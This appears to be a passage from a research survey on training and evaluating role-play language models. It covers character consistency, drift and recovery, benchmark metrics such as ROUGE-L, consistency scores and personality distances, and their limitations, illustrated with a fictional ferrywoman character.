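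The average score on Zhou and colleagues' CharacterBench benchmark was 3.19 after ordinary fine-tuning, 3.57 after training to imitate the large model's usual reasoning, and 3.69 with the full method. Most of the gain therefore came before any role-aware training. The imitation-trained model still scored 3.49 when Tang and colleagues made it skip its reasoning, so much of the benefit may come from better replies in the training data. When they forced it to reason for longer, its average fell to 3.05. These averages cover many aspects of role-play and do not show how the model changes from turn to turn.

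*Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the preferences with rewards that a program can compute. Before replying, the model has to choose which of ten aspects of the character, such as knowledge, style or emotion, matters most at that moment, and then describe it. It earns one reward for choosing the aspect in the reference label, another for the word overlap between its description and a reference description, and a third for the overlap between its reply and a reference reply.

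The model writes several replies to each prompt, and training compares them with one another. If reply $i$ has a total reward of $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Four replies with rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first reply more likely and the last less likely. Some characters earn high rewards more easily than others, so Tang and colleagues also normalise the rewards within seven groups of similar characters.

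They trained on only 650 samples from CharacterBench. Qwen2.5-7B's average on that benchmark rose from 3.73 to 3.83, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.59. This supports their argument that imitation teaches surface behaviour, but supervised fine-tuning slightly helped their other model, Llama-3.2-3B. On SocialBench, a benchmark they had not used in training, Qwen's average rose from 0.727 to 0.769. Human raters also judged it among the best of the models they compared in four-turn conversations.

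A program can check these rewards, but they are only loosely connected to staying in character. The model can correctly name "style" as the important aspect and still write a tidy list. The overlap reward would penalise the list only because its words differ from the reference, and would penalise an excellent new line from Edda for the same reason.

### When the role conflicts with the assistant's values

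A character sometimes has to do things that a helpful assistant would avoid. Suppose Edda never lets anyone cross for free, and a feverish child arrives without money. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains nearly 24,000 such dilemmas. In one, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor problem that would delay an urgent shipment. The model chooses between the role's values and "alignment values", such as legality, and explains its choice.

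An LLM judge sorts each answer into one of four types. In role-following (RF), the model sides firmly with the role, and in role-compromise (RC) it does so after weighing both sides. Alignment-compromise (AC) and alignment-following (AF) are the equivalents for alignment values. The decision bias ratio is the share of answers that side with the role:

$$\text{DBR}=\frac{RF+RC}{RF+RC+AC+AF}$$

Of the 17 models tested, 12 had a ratio below one half. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest at 0.13, and GPT-4.1 had the highest at 0.59. Harder dilemmas made little difference. The published ratios are not all exact. GPT-5.1's four shares add up to only 0.85, so the formula would give 0.29, but the table lists 0.25.

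If Edda lets the child cross free on the first turn, that is a fidelity problem, not drift, though like any early slip it could make later reversion more likely.

Lai and colleagues used answers that favored the role for supervised fine-tuning, and built preference pairs for DPO from answers that favored alignment. Training raised the ratio in all eight categories of role, while asking the model to reason step by step produced only small, unstable gains. Scores on RoleBench, the role-play benchmark from the RoleLLM project, changed little, so a conventional fidelity score can stay almost the same while the character's decisions change considerably.

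After the training, Qwen2.5-7B scored about three percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Lai and colleagues conclude that the training preserved general abilities, but their general benchmarks cover mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness, not whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A developer who wants Edda to be strict about fares would need to check whether this kind of training weakens those refusals before using it to make a model put its role above the law.

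### Rewarding consistency over a whole conversation

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train the model on a history that it has written itself, which none of the methods so far does. The model plays three kinds of simulated person: a patient talking to a therapist, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a partner in open-ended conversation. A second model, which stays fixed during training, plays the therapist, teacher or other speaker.

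They measure consistency in three ways. Let $P$ be the persona prompt, $r_t$ the simulated person's reply at turn $t$, and $J$ the verdict of an LLM judge, which is 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they aren't. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of replies that fit the persona:

$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t)$$

Line-to-line consistency is the share of replies, after the first, that contradict no earlier reply:

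$$C_{\text{line}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t}J(r_i,r_t)$$

The minimum means that one contradiction with any earlier line is enough to give a reply a zero. Question-answer consistency uses $K$ questions about the persona, such as whether Edda trusts strangers. A model answers each question from the conversation up to turn $t$, giving $\hat a_{t,k}$, and the judge compares this with the answer $a_k$ taken from the persona prompt:

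$$C_{\text{Q\&A}}=\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{I}\left[J(a_k,\hat a_{t,k})=1\right]$$

Suppose Edda gives five replies. The fourth is a tidy list, and in the fifth she asks for a fare of three coppers after earlier saying two. If the judge marks the list as inconsistent with her profile, and the profile doesn't mention the fare, prompt-to-line consistency is 0.8. Line-to-line consistency is 0.75, because only the fifth reply contradicts an earlier one. The list doesn't contradict any earlier reply, so a model could revert completely to the assistant persona and still score well on this measure.

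Abdulhai and colleagues generated about 800 dialogues per task, each 10, 20, 40 or 60 turns long. Llama-8B's prompt-to-line consistency was 0.62 in open-ended conversation, 0.66 as the patient and 0.82 as the student. These figures probably overstate the model's consistency, because its instructions reminded it to stay in role and the researchers regenerated replies when it failed to.

The judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, was checked against people who rated excerpts on a six-point scale. Their ratings were then converted to consistent or inconsistent. In the paper's table, the judge agreed with people on 80% of items on average, and people agreed with each other on 73%, but the paper's text gives 77% and 69%. Agreement on prompt-to-line consistency was 75% for open-ended conversation, 90% for the student and 88% for the patient. Agreement on question-answer consistency in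 open-ended conversation was only 50%, which makes the judge's score on that measure a poor basis for a reward.

Prompt-to-line consistency was therefore the only reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote whole dialogues, the judge scored every reply, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm updated the model. The model saw the full history each time, including its own earlier mistakes, so it practised continuing after them.

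Compared with the untrained model, prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. PPO also did better than supervised fine-tuning and KTO, another form of preference training. According to the abstract, the method reduces inconsistency by over 55%, but only the open-ended result exceeds 55%, and it appears to be a rise in consistency rather than a fall in inconsistency. If consistency started at the earlier score of 0.62, a 58.5% rise would bring it to about 0.98 and reduce inconsistency by about 95%.

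Consistency also stayed high in the longer dialogues. This is direct evidence that training can help over many turns, though the average can stay high despite a late decline. A model that stays in character for 55 replies and drifts for the last five still scores 0.92. The test also used the same metric the model was trained on, and people rated only ten dialogues as a further check.

Because the reward compares every reply with the original persona, it may also penalise justified changes, as Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge. A model playing a patient who slowly improves through therapy would lose reward for showing that improvement.

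### Writing a character into the default persona

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) changed the default persona so that the model would have a different character to revert to. They trained three open-weight models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious assistants.

Each persona begins with a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as a humorous assistant's claim that it is not afraid to tease gently. A stronger model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, and its answers become the preferred replies for DPO. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution, and these answers become the rejected replies. The training thus penalises the default assistant's answers, which is desirable for a character that keeps reverting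 to the default.

The trained model then writes 10,000 reflections, such as a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with another copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues fine-tune it on both so that it learns details of the character that the constitution left out.

To test whether the character had replaced the model's default persona, the researchers added an instruction, in eight versions, to 500 prompts, telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier guessed which of the eleven personas had written each reply. Models given the persona only in a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models stayed in character best on average, and better than models whose activations the researchers had pushed towards the persona.

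Another test comes closer to measuring recovery. The original model answered a question as the ordinary assistant, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.86 and 0.95 for the fully trained models and between 0.66 and 0.84 for models that had been through only the DPO stage. So the self-generated data seems to help a model return to its character after an out-of-character reply. However, the researchers planted that reply, and no user objected to it. The test also stopped after one response, so it could not detect relapse.

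These personas are also easier to maintain than Edda, because a model playing a sarcastic assistant can still speak as an assistant. One of the paper's examples even mentions being "just a language model". A model playing Edda also has to stay consistent about her river town and show no knowledge of the world beyond it. Resisting instructions to drop a persona is not always desirable, since a user may sincerely want the role-play to stop.

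### What the evaluations covered

Only the multi-turn reinforcement learning study compared conversations of different lengths, and none of the main evaluations included a user's correction.

| Method | Over turns | Under disturbance | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| APC preference training, Peng and Shang | No, single questions | One worked example, a request to Spartacus for C++ books | No |
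| Role-Aware Reasoning, Tang and colleagues | Benchmark averages only | Only as part of benchmark scores | No |
| Character-R1, Tang and colleagues | Four-turn chats, judged as a whole | Only as part of benchmark scores | No |
| RoleCDE training, Lai and colleagues | No, single decisions | Conflicts between role and alignment values | No |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning, Abdulhai and colleagues | Yes, 10 to 60 turns | Ordinary pressure from a therapist or teacher | No |
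| Open Character Training, Maiya and colleagues | One follow-up reply | Eight instructions to drop the character | No, but one test follows a planted out-of-character reply |

### The risk of repetition

Suppose Edda answers every message with "Two coppers, and you row if the wind drops." The line fits her profile, never contradicts her earlier replies, and gives no reason to change the answer to any question about her. It could score 1 on all three of Abdulhai and colleagues' metrics, which don't measure variety or whether the reply answers the question. A model trained on such a score may learn to restate its profile and avoid saying anything new.

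The evidence for this is indirect. Before training, Mistral-7B scored 0.96 on prompt-to-line consistency in open-ended conversation and Llama-8B scored 0.62. But Abdulhai and colleagues describe Llama's replies as more complex and suspect a trade-off between richness and stability. In the Character-R1 experiments, Llama-3.2-3B got better at keeping its character's attributes, but its engagement score fell from 3.32 to 2.97. Neither result shows that the models repeated themselves, but both fit the idea that greater consistency makes replies less lively.

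Developers have some protection against this. ΔAPC gives no credit for neutral replies. Character-R1 penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point, which should help preserve its fluency, though it also keeps Edda closer to the assistant. More varied training data may help too. Maiya and colleagues found that conversations between two copies of a model were much more diverse than its written reflections, and that adding them to the training data improved the quality of its later replies.

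Repetition can also distort a drift test. If Edda always talked about coppers, the test would show no drift over 50 turns, and she would appear to recover as soon as a user complained. Testers can catch this by reporting both the consistency score and how much of each reply repeats earlier ones, and by checking that each reply answers the question.

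## What role-playing accuracy and character fidelity scores measure

Researchers use the words "accuracy" and "fidelity" for three kinds of score: tests of what the character knows, measures of word overlap with the character's own lines, and raters' judgments of whether a reply suits the character. These scores can differ for the same reply. For example, a user asks the ferrywoman Edda what a crossing costs. Her own line is "Two coppers, and you row if the wind drops", but the model playing her replies, "The fare is two coppers, and you may need to row if the wind drops." The reply would pass a knowledge test because the price is right, and it would do well on word overlap because it contains every word of her line. But it is far too polite for her, so a rater who had read her profile would probably mark it down.

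The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) separates character fidelity from abilities that don't depend on the character, such as fluency. Many benchmarks average the two, so a model can raise its average without portraying its character more faithfully.

### Choosing, knowing and refusing

The simplest score is accuracy on multiple-choice questions. SocialBench, one of the benchmarks Tang and colleagues used to test role-aware reasoning, has more than 6,000 questions about 500 characters. They cover a character's knowledge and style, but also skills such as detecting sarcasm. If $c_i$ is the model's choice on question $i$ and $k_i$ is the answer marked correct, its accuracy over $N$ questions is

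$$\text{Acc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}[c_i=k_i]$$

A model that gets 15 of 20 questions right scores 0.75. With four options per question, guessing would already earn about 0.25.

High accuracy shows that a model can recognise an in-character answer, but not that it would write one. A model could pick Edda's curt line out of four options and still produce a tidy list when writing its own reply. Zhou and colleagues similarly object that multiple-choice tests oversimplify role-play and cannot fully assess what a model generates.

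Lu, Yu and colleagues also used multiple choice to test the models they trained with Ditto, but a judge model chooses the answers. The role-playing model gets a one-line introduction to its character and answers roughly five questions. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, then reads the dialogue and picks which of four characters the model was playing. The identity score is the share of correct picks, so a model whose dialogues contained no clues to its character would score about 0.25.

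The largest Qwen model scored 0.54 on identity without role-play training and 0.90 with Ditto. The test's difficulty depends on the three wrong options. Edda's tidy list for a journey upriver might pass if the alternatives were Cleopatra, a robot and a king of England, but probably not if they were three other boatmen. The user's questions may also help the judge, since a question about the Cheshire Cat points to Alice whatever the reply. The questions can't have given away every answer, or the untrained model would have scored higher. Still, a high identity score shows only that the dialogue fits the intended character better than it fits the three others.

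For knowledge, the judge receives the facts behind each question and checks the reply against them. The paper first describes this as a true-or-false decision, but its results table gives scores from 1 to 10.

For refusal, people labelled every question as inside or outside the character's knowledge, and the judge decides whether the model refused to answer. The paper's description suggests that the score is the share of questions on which the model's behaviour matches the label. Suppose Edda gets five questions, two of them about places beyond the next valley. A model that answers every question scores 0.6, and one that refuses every question scores 0.4, so the mix of questions affects the score. A refusal can also be correct without sounding like the character. "I'm sorry, I don't have information about that" would probably count as a refusal, though Edda would never say it.

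Identity and knowledge scores can diverge. Xingchen, a commercial role-play platform, scored higher than GPT-4-Turbo on identity (0.85 vs. 0.70) but lower on knowledge (5.90 vs. 7.33). When Lu, Yu and colleagues gave their smallest model the relevant facts about its character, its knowledge score rose from 3.77 to 4.40, but its identity score rose only from 0.76 to 0.77.

### Overlap with a reference answer

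RoleLLM's benchmark, RoleBench, uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. A program finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and a reference answer, though the words need not be next to each other. If this series has $L$ words, the reply $n$ and the reference $m$, the usual form of the score is

$$P=\frac{L}{n},\qquad R=\frac{L}{m},\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

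With Edda's own nine-word line as the reference, the polite reply about the fare has 15 words and contains all nine in order, so $P$ is 0.6, $R$ is 1 and $F$ is 0.75. "Two coppers, and you row if the wind rises" scores 0.89, although it reverses the condition. "Same as yesterday, stranger. Pay first" scores 0, even though it sounds just like Edda.

Wang and colleagues compare each model's replies with three kinds of reference:

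- RAW references are ordinary answers to general requests, with no character involved. Wang and colleagues use them to measure the accuracy of a response.
- CUS references answer the same requests in the character's style.
- SPE references answer questions about the character's own life and knowledge.

If Edda reverts to the default assistant persona, her RAW score may rise because her answers may be closer to the RAW references. Alpaca, a general model without role-play training, scored 35.3 out of 100 on RAW, close to the 37.6 scored by the role-play model RoleLLaMA-7B. The gap was wider on CUS, where Alpaca scored 24.2 and RoleLLaMA-7B scored 32.9.

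The source of the references also affects the scores. GPT-4, prompted to play each character, wrote the CUS references, and the same set-up then got the highest CUS score in English, 57.6. Part of that score must come from comparing GPT-4's responses with references GPT-4 wrote.

ROUGE-L scores also did not match human preferences. Character.AI averaged 39.3 over the three kinds of reference, and RoleLLaMA-7B averaged 36.2. Yet when three graduate students compared each system's answers with those of the GPT-4 set-up, they preferred Character.AI's 30% of the time and RoleLLaMA's 52%. The two ROUGE averages are not strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues tested Character.AI on only 500 questions, which they had to enter by hand.

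*Role-playing Prompt Framework* (2024) uses ROUGE-L to compare models' replies with GPT-4o's. It acknowledges that role-play replies are open-ended, but argues that good ones share plot details, pronouns and catchphrases. After fine-tuning, one model's score rose from 16.3 to about 21. This shows that the model's wording moved closer to GPT-4o's, but not whether its role-playing improved.

*RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) criticises most role-play benchmarks for reducing conversations to isolated questions and answers, the format RoleBench uses. Scores from this format also cannot show drift.

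### Distance from a personality profile

A tester can also measure a character's personality and compare it with a known profile. The quickest way is to have the model fill in a personality questionnaire as the character. But *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs* (2024) cites earlier work in which such self-reports could conflict with the personality the model displayed.

InCharacter instead has the character answer open interview questions in its own words, and an LLM judge converts each answer into a rating on the questionnaire's scale. If asked whether she trusts people she has just met, Edda might say, "I trust their coppers." The judge would then record strong disagreement with the statement that she trusts people easily.

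A judge prompt in *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025) works in much the same way. It uses a seven-point scale for the Myers-Briggs test, on which 1 means "very much so" and 7 means "not at all". Many questionnaires number their answers in the opposite direction, so a tester who combined the two without reversing one would wrongly score Edda as trusting.

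Even an interview can miss how a character behaves when nobody is asking about it, so *PsyPlay* (2025) judges personality from the dialogue itself.

Once the tester has a measured profile, the simplest error is the sum of its distances from the reference profile. If $s_k$ is the measured score on trait $k$ and $s_k^*$ is the reference score, then

$$E=\sum_{k}|s_k-s_k^*|$$

*CharacterGPT* (2024) reports a character's error on the facets, or parts, of each Big Five personality trait. GPT-4 matched the human reference exactly on three of the six facets of openness, but it was 25 points too low on feelings, 19 too low on actions and 25 too high on ideas, for a total error of 69. Its average openness score was still only about 3 points below the reference (70.8 versus 74.0), because the errors largely cancelled out. Comparing only trait averages can therefore make a distorted character look accurate.

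A model can also get a low error by showing no personality. In the same test, ChatGPT got a neutral score of exactly 50 on 11 of the 18 facets of openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. For gregariousness, 50 happened to be the correct score. Neutral scores produce less error when the character is more moderate.

Cheng and colleagues turn the error into a similarity score for PsyMem. With $n$ traits, each on a scale from 1 to 5, it is

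$$1-\text{NED}=1-\frac{1}{5-1}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(X_i-X_{i,\text{ref}}\right)^2}$$

where NED stands for normalised Euclidean distance, $X_i$ is the model's score on trait $i$ and $X_{i,\text{ref}}$ is the score in the profile. They report the result out of 100.

Suppose Edda's profile gives her 1 for agreeableness, and the model playing her scores 3 but matches the other four Big Five traits exactly. Its similarity score is 78, even though it shows none of the ferrywoman's bad temper. A model with no personality, which scores 3 on every trait, gets 75 if the character's traits are all 2s and 4s. Scores in the high seventies are therefore less impressive than they look.

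### Ratings of a reply

CharacterEval is a Chinese benchmark with 1,785 dialogues and 77 characters from novels and scripts. As *CPO* (2025) describes it, there are 4,564 test examples, which a reward model called CharacterRM scores on 12 measures. Human annotations supplied the training data for CharacterRM. The measures fall into three groups:

- Conversational ability covers fluency, coherence and consistency.
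- Character consistency covers how much the character's knowledge shows, whether it is accurate, whether the model invents things, and whether the character's behaviour and speech fit.
- Attractiveness covers human-likeness, communication skills, variety of expression and empathy.

*Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) counts 13 measures because it includes a separate personality test. In a similar evaluation, *Neeko* (2024) defines behaviour as actions, expressions and tones, which role-play models often write in brackets, and speech as the character's patterns of expression. If Edda spits over the side of the boat and then says "Great question!", she might score well on behaviour and badly on speech.

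Most replies in ordinary dialogue reveal little about the character, which limits what rating them can measure. If a passenger asks Edda to pass a rope, her answer probably won't show what she knows about the next valley. CharacterBench (Zhou et al.) calls features such as this knowledge sparse because they appear only in some replies, while dense features, such as human-likeness, appear in every reply. The benchmark has 22,859 human-annotated samples covering 3,956 characters and 11 dimensions.

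| Aspect | Dimensions | What the rater looks for | Type | Original scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Memory consistency | Agreement with facts and events from the conversation | Sparse | 4 points |
| Knowledge | Fact accuracy; boundary consistency | True facts about the character; no knowledge from outside the character's world | Sparse | 4 points; 3 points |
| Persona | Attribute consistency; behaviour consistency | Agreement with the profile's identity, views and way of speaking | Sparse | 4 points, or 3 for behaviour with human-made queries |
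| Emotion | Emotional self-regulation; empathetic responsiveness | Management of the character's own emotions; recognising and soothing the user's | Sparse | 4 points |
| Morality | Morality stability; morality robustness | Good morals after toxic questions; good morals despite an immoral profile | Dense | 2 points |
| Believability | Human-likeness; engagement | Natural replies; the user's interest and emotional connection | Dense | 5 points |

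For each sparse dimension, Zhou and colleagues write a question meant to draw out a piece of information from the profile or the dialogue. In one example, a user asks a character from seventeenth-century England about computers, and a reply that starts "Of course, computers" shows knowledge the character shouldn't have. Each item includes the earlier dialogue, and the model under test writes only the last reply. Two people marked each sample, a third helped settle disagreements, and a model called CharacterJudge was trained on their marks.

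Zhou and colleagues convert all scores to a five-point scale so they can average them. If the conversion turns the lowest mark into 1 and the highest into 5, one step down lowers the score by four points on morality but only one on engagement. Differences between dimensions then depend partly on how many marks the raters could choose from.

The average also rewards qualities that a faithful character may lack. Edda would lose marks on empathetic responsiveness for being as short-tempered as her profile requires, and a model that convincingly plays a villain would lose marks on morality robustness. The average can also hide large differences between dimensions. Tang and colleagues forced one model to reason for longer, and it got the highest morality stability score of all the methods they compared, 4.96, but the lowest attribute consistency score on automatically written questions, 2.58.

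Some evidence suggests that CharacterBench scores predict how people rate a model in conversation. Ten annotators each held conversations of at least 20 turns with ten models and two characters, then rated the models overall. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.73 for CharacterBench, 0.38 for SocialBench and 0.21 for CharacterEval. However, Zhou and colleagues created CharacterBench and ran the comparison themselves, and its correlation was only 0.53 for non-fictional characters. Overall ratings may also reflect how entertaining a conversation was as much as the model's fidelity to the character.

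Some evaluations give a single overall score. A judge prompt in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) lists seven considerations, including character consistency, plot progression and safety. An exciting plot could then offset a failure to stay in character, and the score would not show it. The prompt also specifies a rating from 1 to 10 and, in the next sentence, a whole number between 0 and 9.

Checklists make it easier to see why a reply got its score. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, use them to study professional roles such as a cardiologist. They describe PersonaGym, RAIDEN, CharacterEval and CharacterBench as benchmarks that test whether a model behaves consistently with a target identity or description. Their own measure, "persona embodiment fidelity", is narrower, with a judge checking whether the reply reflects the role's perspective,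 experience and values. They convert the share of checks passed into a score from 1 to 5. If the scale runs linearly from 1 for no passes to 5 for all passes, a reply that passes three of four checks scores 4.

Ji and colleagues separately measured how well models followed explicit instructions, using a program that checks rules such as "no commas". Adding a persona lowered this score by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models they tested, but the expert content became deeper in seven of them. An accuracy score based on following instructions can therefore fall while a model gets better at the substance of its role.

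### Penalties and single sentences

In CoSER's evaluation, models act out simulated scenes and a judge deducts points for flaws. Suppose a scene starts at 100 points, and the judge deducts 5 for a minor flaw and 20 for a serious one. If Edda calls a stranger "my friend" and later produces a tidy list, and the judge rates one flaw minor and the other serious, she scores 75. Penalties can tie a low score to specific mistakes, which is hard with a mark out of five. But a dull performance with no mistakes can score very well, and a longer scene gives the character more chances to lose points unless the scoring corrects for length. The total is also the same whether the flaws come early or late.

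*Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) scores individual sentences within a response. If three of five sentences in a reply sound like Edda and two sound like an assistant, a simple sentence-level score is 0.6. A rater who gives the whole reply one mark might miss the slip or mark the reply too low because of it. Sentence-level scoring should help most with long replies. However, some sentences, such as "The river is high today," would suit Edda and almost anyone else, so a tester has to decide whether to count them as successes or exclude them from the calculation.

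### Different quantities with similar names

Papers use the word "fidelity" for very different measurements. In *PsyAgent* (2026), "trait fidelity" is a human rating of the Big Five traits on a scale from 1 to 7. On work tasks, it rose from 4.35 to 4.83 when the model used the paper's method. Lai and colleagues use "role-playing fidelity" for word overlap with RoleBench answers, which helps explain why their score hardly changed when their characters' decisions changed.

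| Paper | Quantity | Scale | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto, Lu, Yu and colleagues | "Consistent role identity": correct picks among four characters | 0 to 1 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| RoleLLM, Wang and colleagues | "Response accuracy": overlap with an answer written without a character | 0 to 100 | ROUGE-L |
| RoleCDE, Lai and colleagues | "Role-playing fidelity": overlap with RoleBench answers | ROUGE scores | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L |
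| CharacterBench, Zhou and colleagues | "Fact accuracy": correctness of facts about the character in one reply | 4 points, converted to 5 | People, then CharacterJudge |
| PsyMem, Cheng and colleagues | "Character fidelity": average of four profile similarities and memory accuracy | 0 to 100 | GPT-4o |
| *PsyAgent* | "Trait fidelity": average rating of Big Five traits | 1 to 7 | People |
| Ji and colleagues | "Persona embodiment fidelity": share of checks passed | 1 to 5 | LLM judge |

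A fidelity score of 80 in PsyMem is not equivalent to a 4 out of 5 in Ji and colleagues' study, even though both are 80% of the maximum. A profile that is slightly wrong on every trait can score 80 in PsyMem, while a reply that scores 4 in Ji and colleagues' study fails some checks outright.

### How close general and role-play models can score

Cheng and colleagues' results for PsyMem show how much a fidelity average depends on its parts. They took 50 characters from novels published after June 2024, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and used ten scenes for each character. Two characters talked for up to 15 turns, and GPT-4o scored the dialogue three times. The fidelity average combines five scores: four for similarity in personality, values, social and leadership style, and behaviour in conflicts, and one for accuracy on memory questions. Human-likeness is scored separately,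 based on whether GPT-4o takes the dialogue for human writing.

| Model | Type | Personality | Values | Behaviour in conflicts | Memory | Fidelity average | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 79.1 | 80.1 | 73.3 | 94.4 | 80.9 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 81.0 | 81.4 | 77.1 | 95.0 | 82.5 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General | 77.4 | 80.0 | 76.5 | 85.6 | 79.1 | 64.4 |
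| CharacterGLM-6B | Role-play | 80.7 | 80.7 | 71.2 | 40.2 | 70.4 | 52.8 |
| CoSER-70B | Role-play | 81.2 | 81.9 | 76.4 | 93.0 | 82.3 | 81.8 |
| PsyMem-Qwen | Role-play | 80.4 | 81.7 | 78.5 | 91.8 | 82.6 | 87.6 |

All 16 models in the full comparison scored between 76.5 and 81.2 on personality and between 79.1 and 81.9 on values. On the five-point scale, the personality scores correspond to a typical error of about 0.75 to 0.95 points per trait. The models may have been about equally accurate, but the formula also compresses the differences between scores. Cheng and colleagues did not include a model playing no character, so it is hard to tell how much of a score of 80, if any, comes from role-play.

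Memory scores ranged from 40.2 to 95.0 and affected the ranking far more. CharacterGLM-6B finished ten points behind GPT-4o on the fidelity average, but excluding memory scores would have put it slightly ahead, at 78.0 to 77.5. Its personality score was also higher than GPT-4o's, though a reader who saw only the averages might conclude that it was much worse at portraying personality.

Memory also accounts for much of the benefit of training. The Llama version of PsyMem gained 2.07 points of fidelity over its starting model, about two-thirds of it from memory. Its score for behaviour in conflicts fell by 1.5. The Qwen version gained 3.50 points and improved on all five parts of the score. If a developer trained a model to play Edda and saw a similar rise in fidelity, the model might only have become better at remembering her brother's name. To find out whether it also portrayed her temper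 more accurately, the developer would need its agreeableness score and a sample of its replies.

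## Whether existing role-play benchmarks can show drift or recovery

A developer can judge how bad-tempered Edda is from a sample of her replies, but the sample cannot show drift if it mixes replies from the start and end of a conversation. Most published role-play scores have this problem because they either average a whole conversation or rate a single reply.

To show drift, a test has to meet four conditions:

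- It measures the same quantity at several points. If turn 3 tests what Edda knows about fares and turn 30 tests her temper, the scores may differ only because the questions do.
- The conversation lasts long enough for drift to happen. Edda slipped after about twenty exchanges, so she would have passed a ten-turn test.
- The results give scores by turn, or at least by group of turns.
- There is a reference condition, a fixed standard such as the character profile with which to compare the replies.

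To show recovery, it also needs:

- a disturbance that pulls the character out of role, such as a run of practical questions
- a correction in some conversations and none in others, since Edda might have returned to her role without one
- measurements at several later turns, to catch a relapse

### Three models with the same average

Suppose a judge rates three models on a five-point scale over ten turns.

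| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Model B | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Model C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

Model A is slightly out of character throughout, but it doesn't drift. Model B loses 1.6 points over nine steps, or about 0.18 a turn. At that rate, it would reach the lowest mark, 1, at about turn 24. A benchmark that reported only the mean would rank the two equally.

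Model B's problem is visible in its last score, but Model C's is not. Model C ends on 5.0, as a model that never slipped would, and its first and last scores are the same. Only the turn-by-turn scores show that it spent four turns out of character, and even they don't show why it returned to character at turn 8. The user may have complained, or may have just gone back to talking about the river. To find out, a tester would need similar conversations in which the character slips and the user doesn't complain.

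### How long the dialogues are

Luz de Araujo and colleagues say that dialogues in role-play datasets are usually about five to ten turns long. Lu, Li and colleagues list average lengths for eight earlier datasets in their RoleMRC paper, and only three are in that range: Ditto, ChatHaruhi (5.5) and CharacterEval (9.3). RoleLLM, Character100 and MMRole average fewer than five turns, while Character-LLM and CharacterGLM average more than 13. The median of the eight averages is 5.3 and the mean is 6.9, so the five-to-ten range describes a typical dataset fairly well, but individual datasets vary much more than it suggests.

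Turn counts for the same benchmark can differ between papers. Zhou and colleagues drew some of the dialogues in CharacterBench from CharacterEval's test set and report that these average 3.2 turns, about a third of the figure in the RoleMRC paper. They count 4,563 such dialogues, almost exactly the number of test examples in CharacterEval, so they probably counted only the turns before each tested reply. If so, a typical CharacterEval item tests a character after about three turns.

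### What the main evaluations record

The table covers four benchmarks, two methods that train with rewards, and two newer evaluations. Of the newer evaluations, *Beyond Static Persona Consistency* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores a character's fixed traits separately from its changing mood, and *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) follows simulated investors through 102 trading days.

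| Evaluation | Turns per dialogue | Scores by position | Reference condition | Disturbance | Measured after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterBench, Zhou and colleagues | 11.2 on average, mostly preset | No, one final reply | Profile, known facts or earlier dialogue | Questions outside the character's world; toxic questions | No |
| RMTBench, Xiang and colleagues | More than 20 rounds | Yes, averaged over all qualities and both languages | Profile, user's stated preferences | Questions about the AI behind the character; sensitive topics | No |
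| RoleMRC, Lu, Li and colleagues | 1 or 2 in the types scored | No | Reference answers; rules for each type of item | User insists after a refusal | No |
| CoSER | 13.2 in its conversations from novels | No, points deducted over a scene | List of possible flaws | Only what the scene contains | No |
| Character-R1, Tang and colleagues | Single replies; four-turn chats | No | Benchmark criteria; human ratings | Only as part of the benchmark | No |
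| Multi-turn reinforcement learning, Abdulhai and colleagues | 10 to 60 | Averages for each dialogue length | Persona prompt | Ordinary pressure from a therapist or teacher | No |
| Dynamic Persona Coherence, Qi and colleagues | About 29 per run | No, averages | Fixed traits and a calculated mood | Emotional events | Rewritten reply only |
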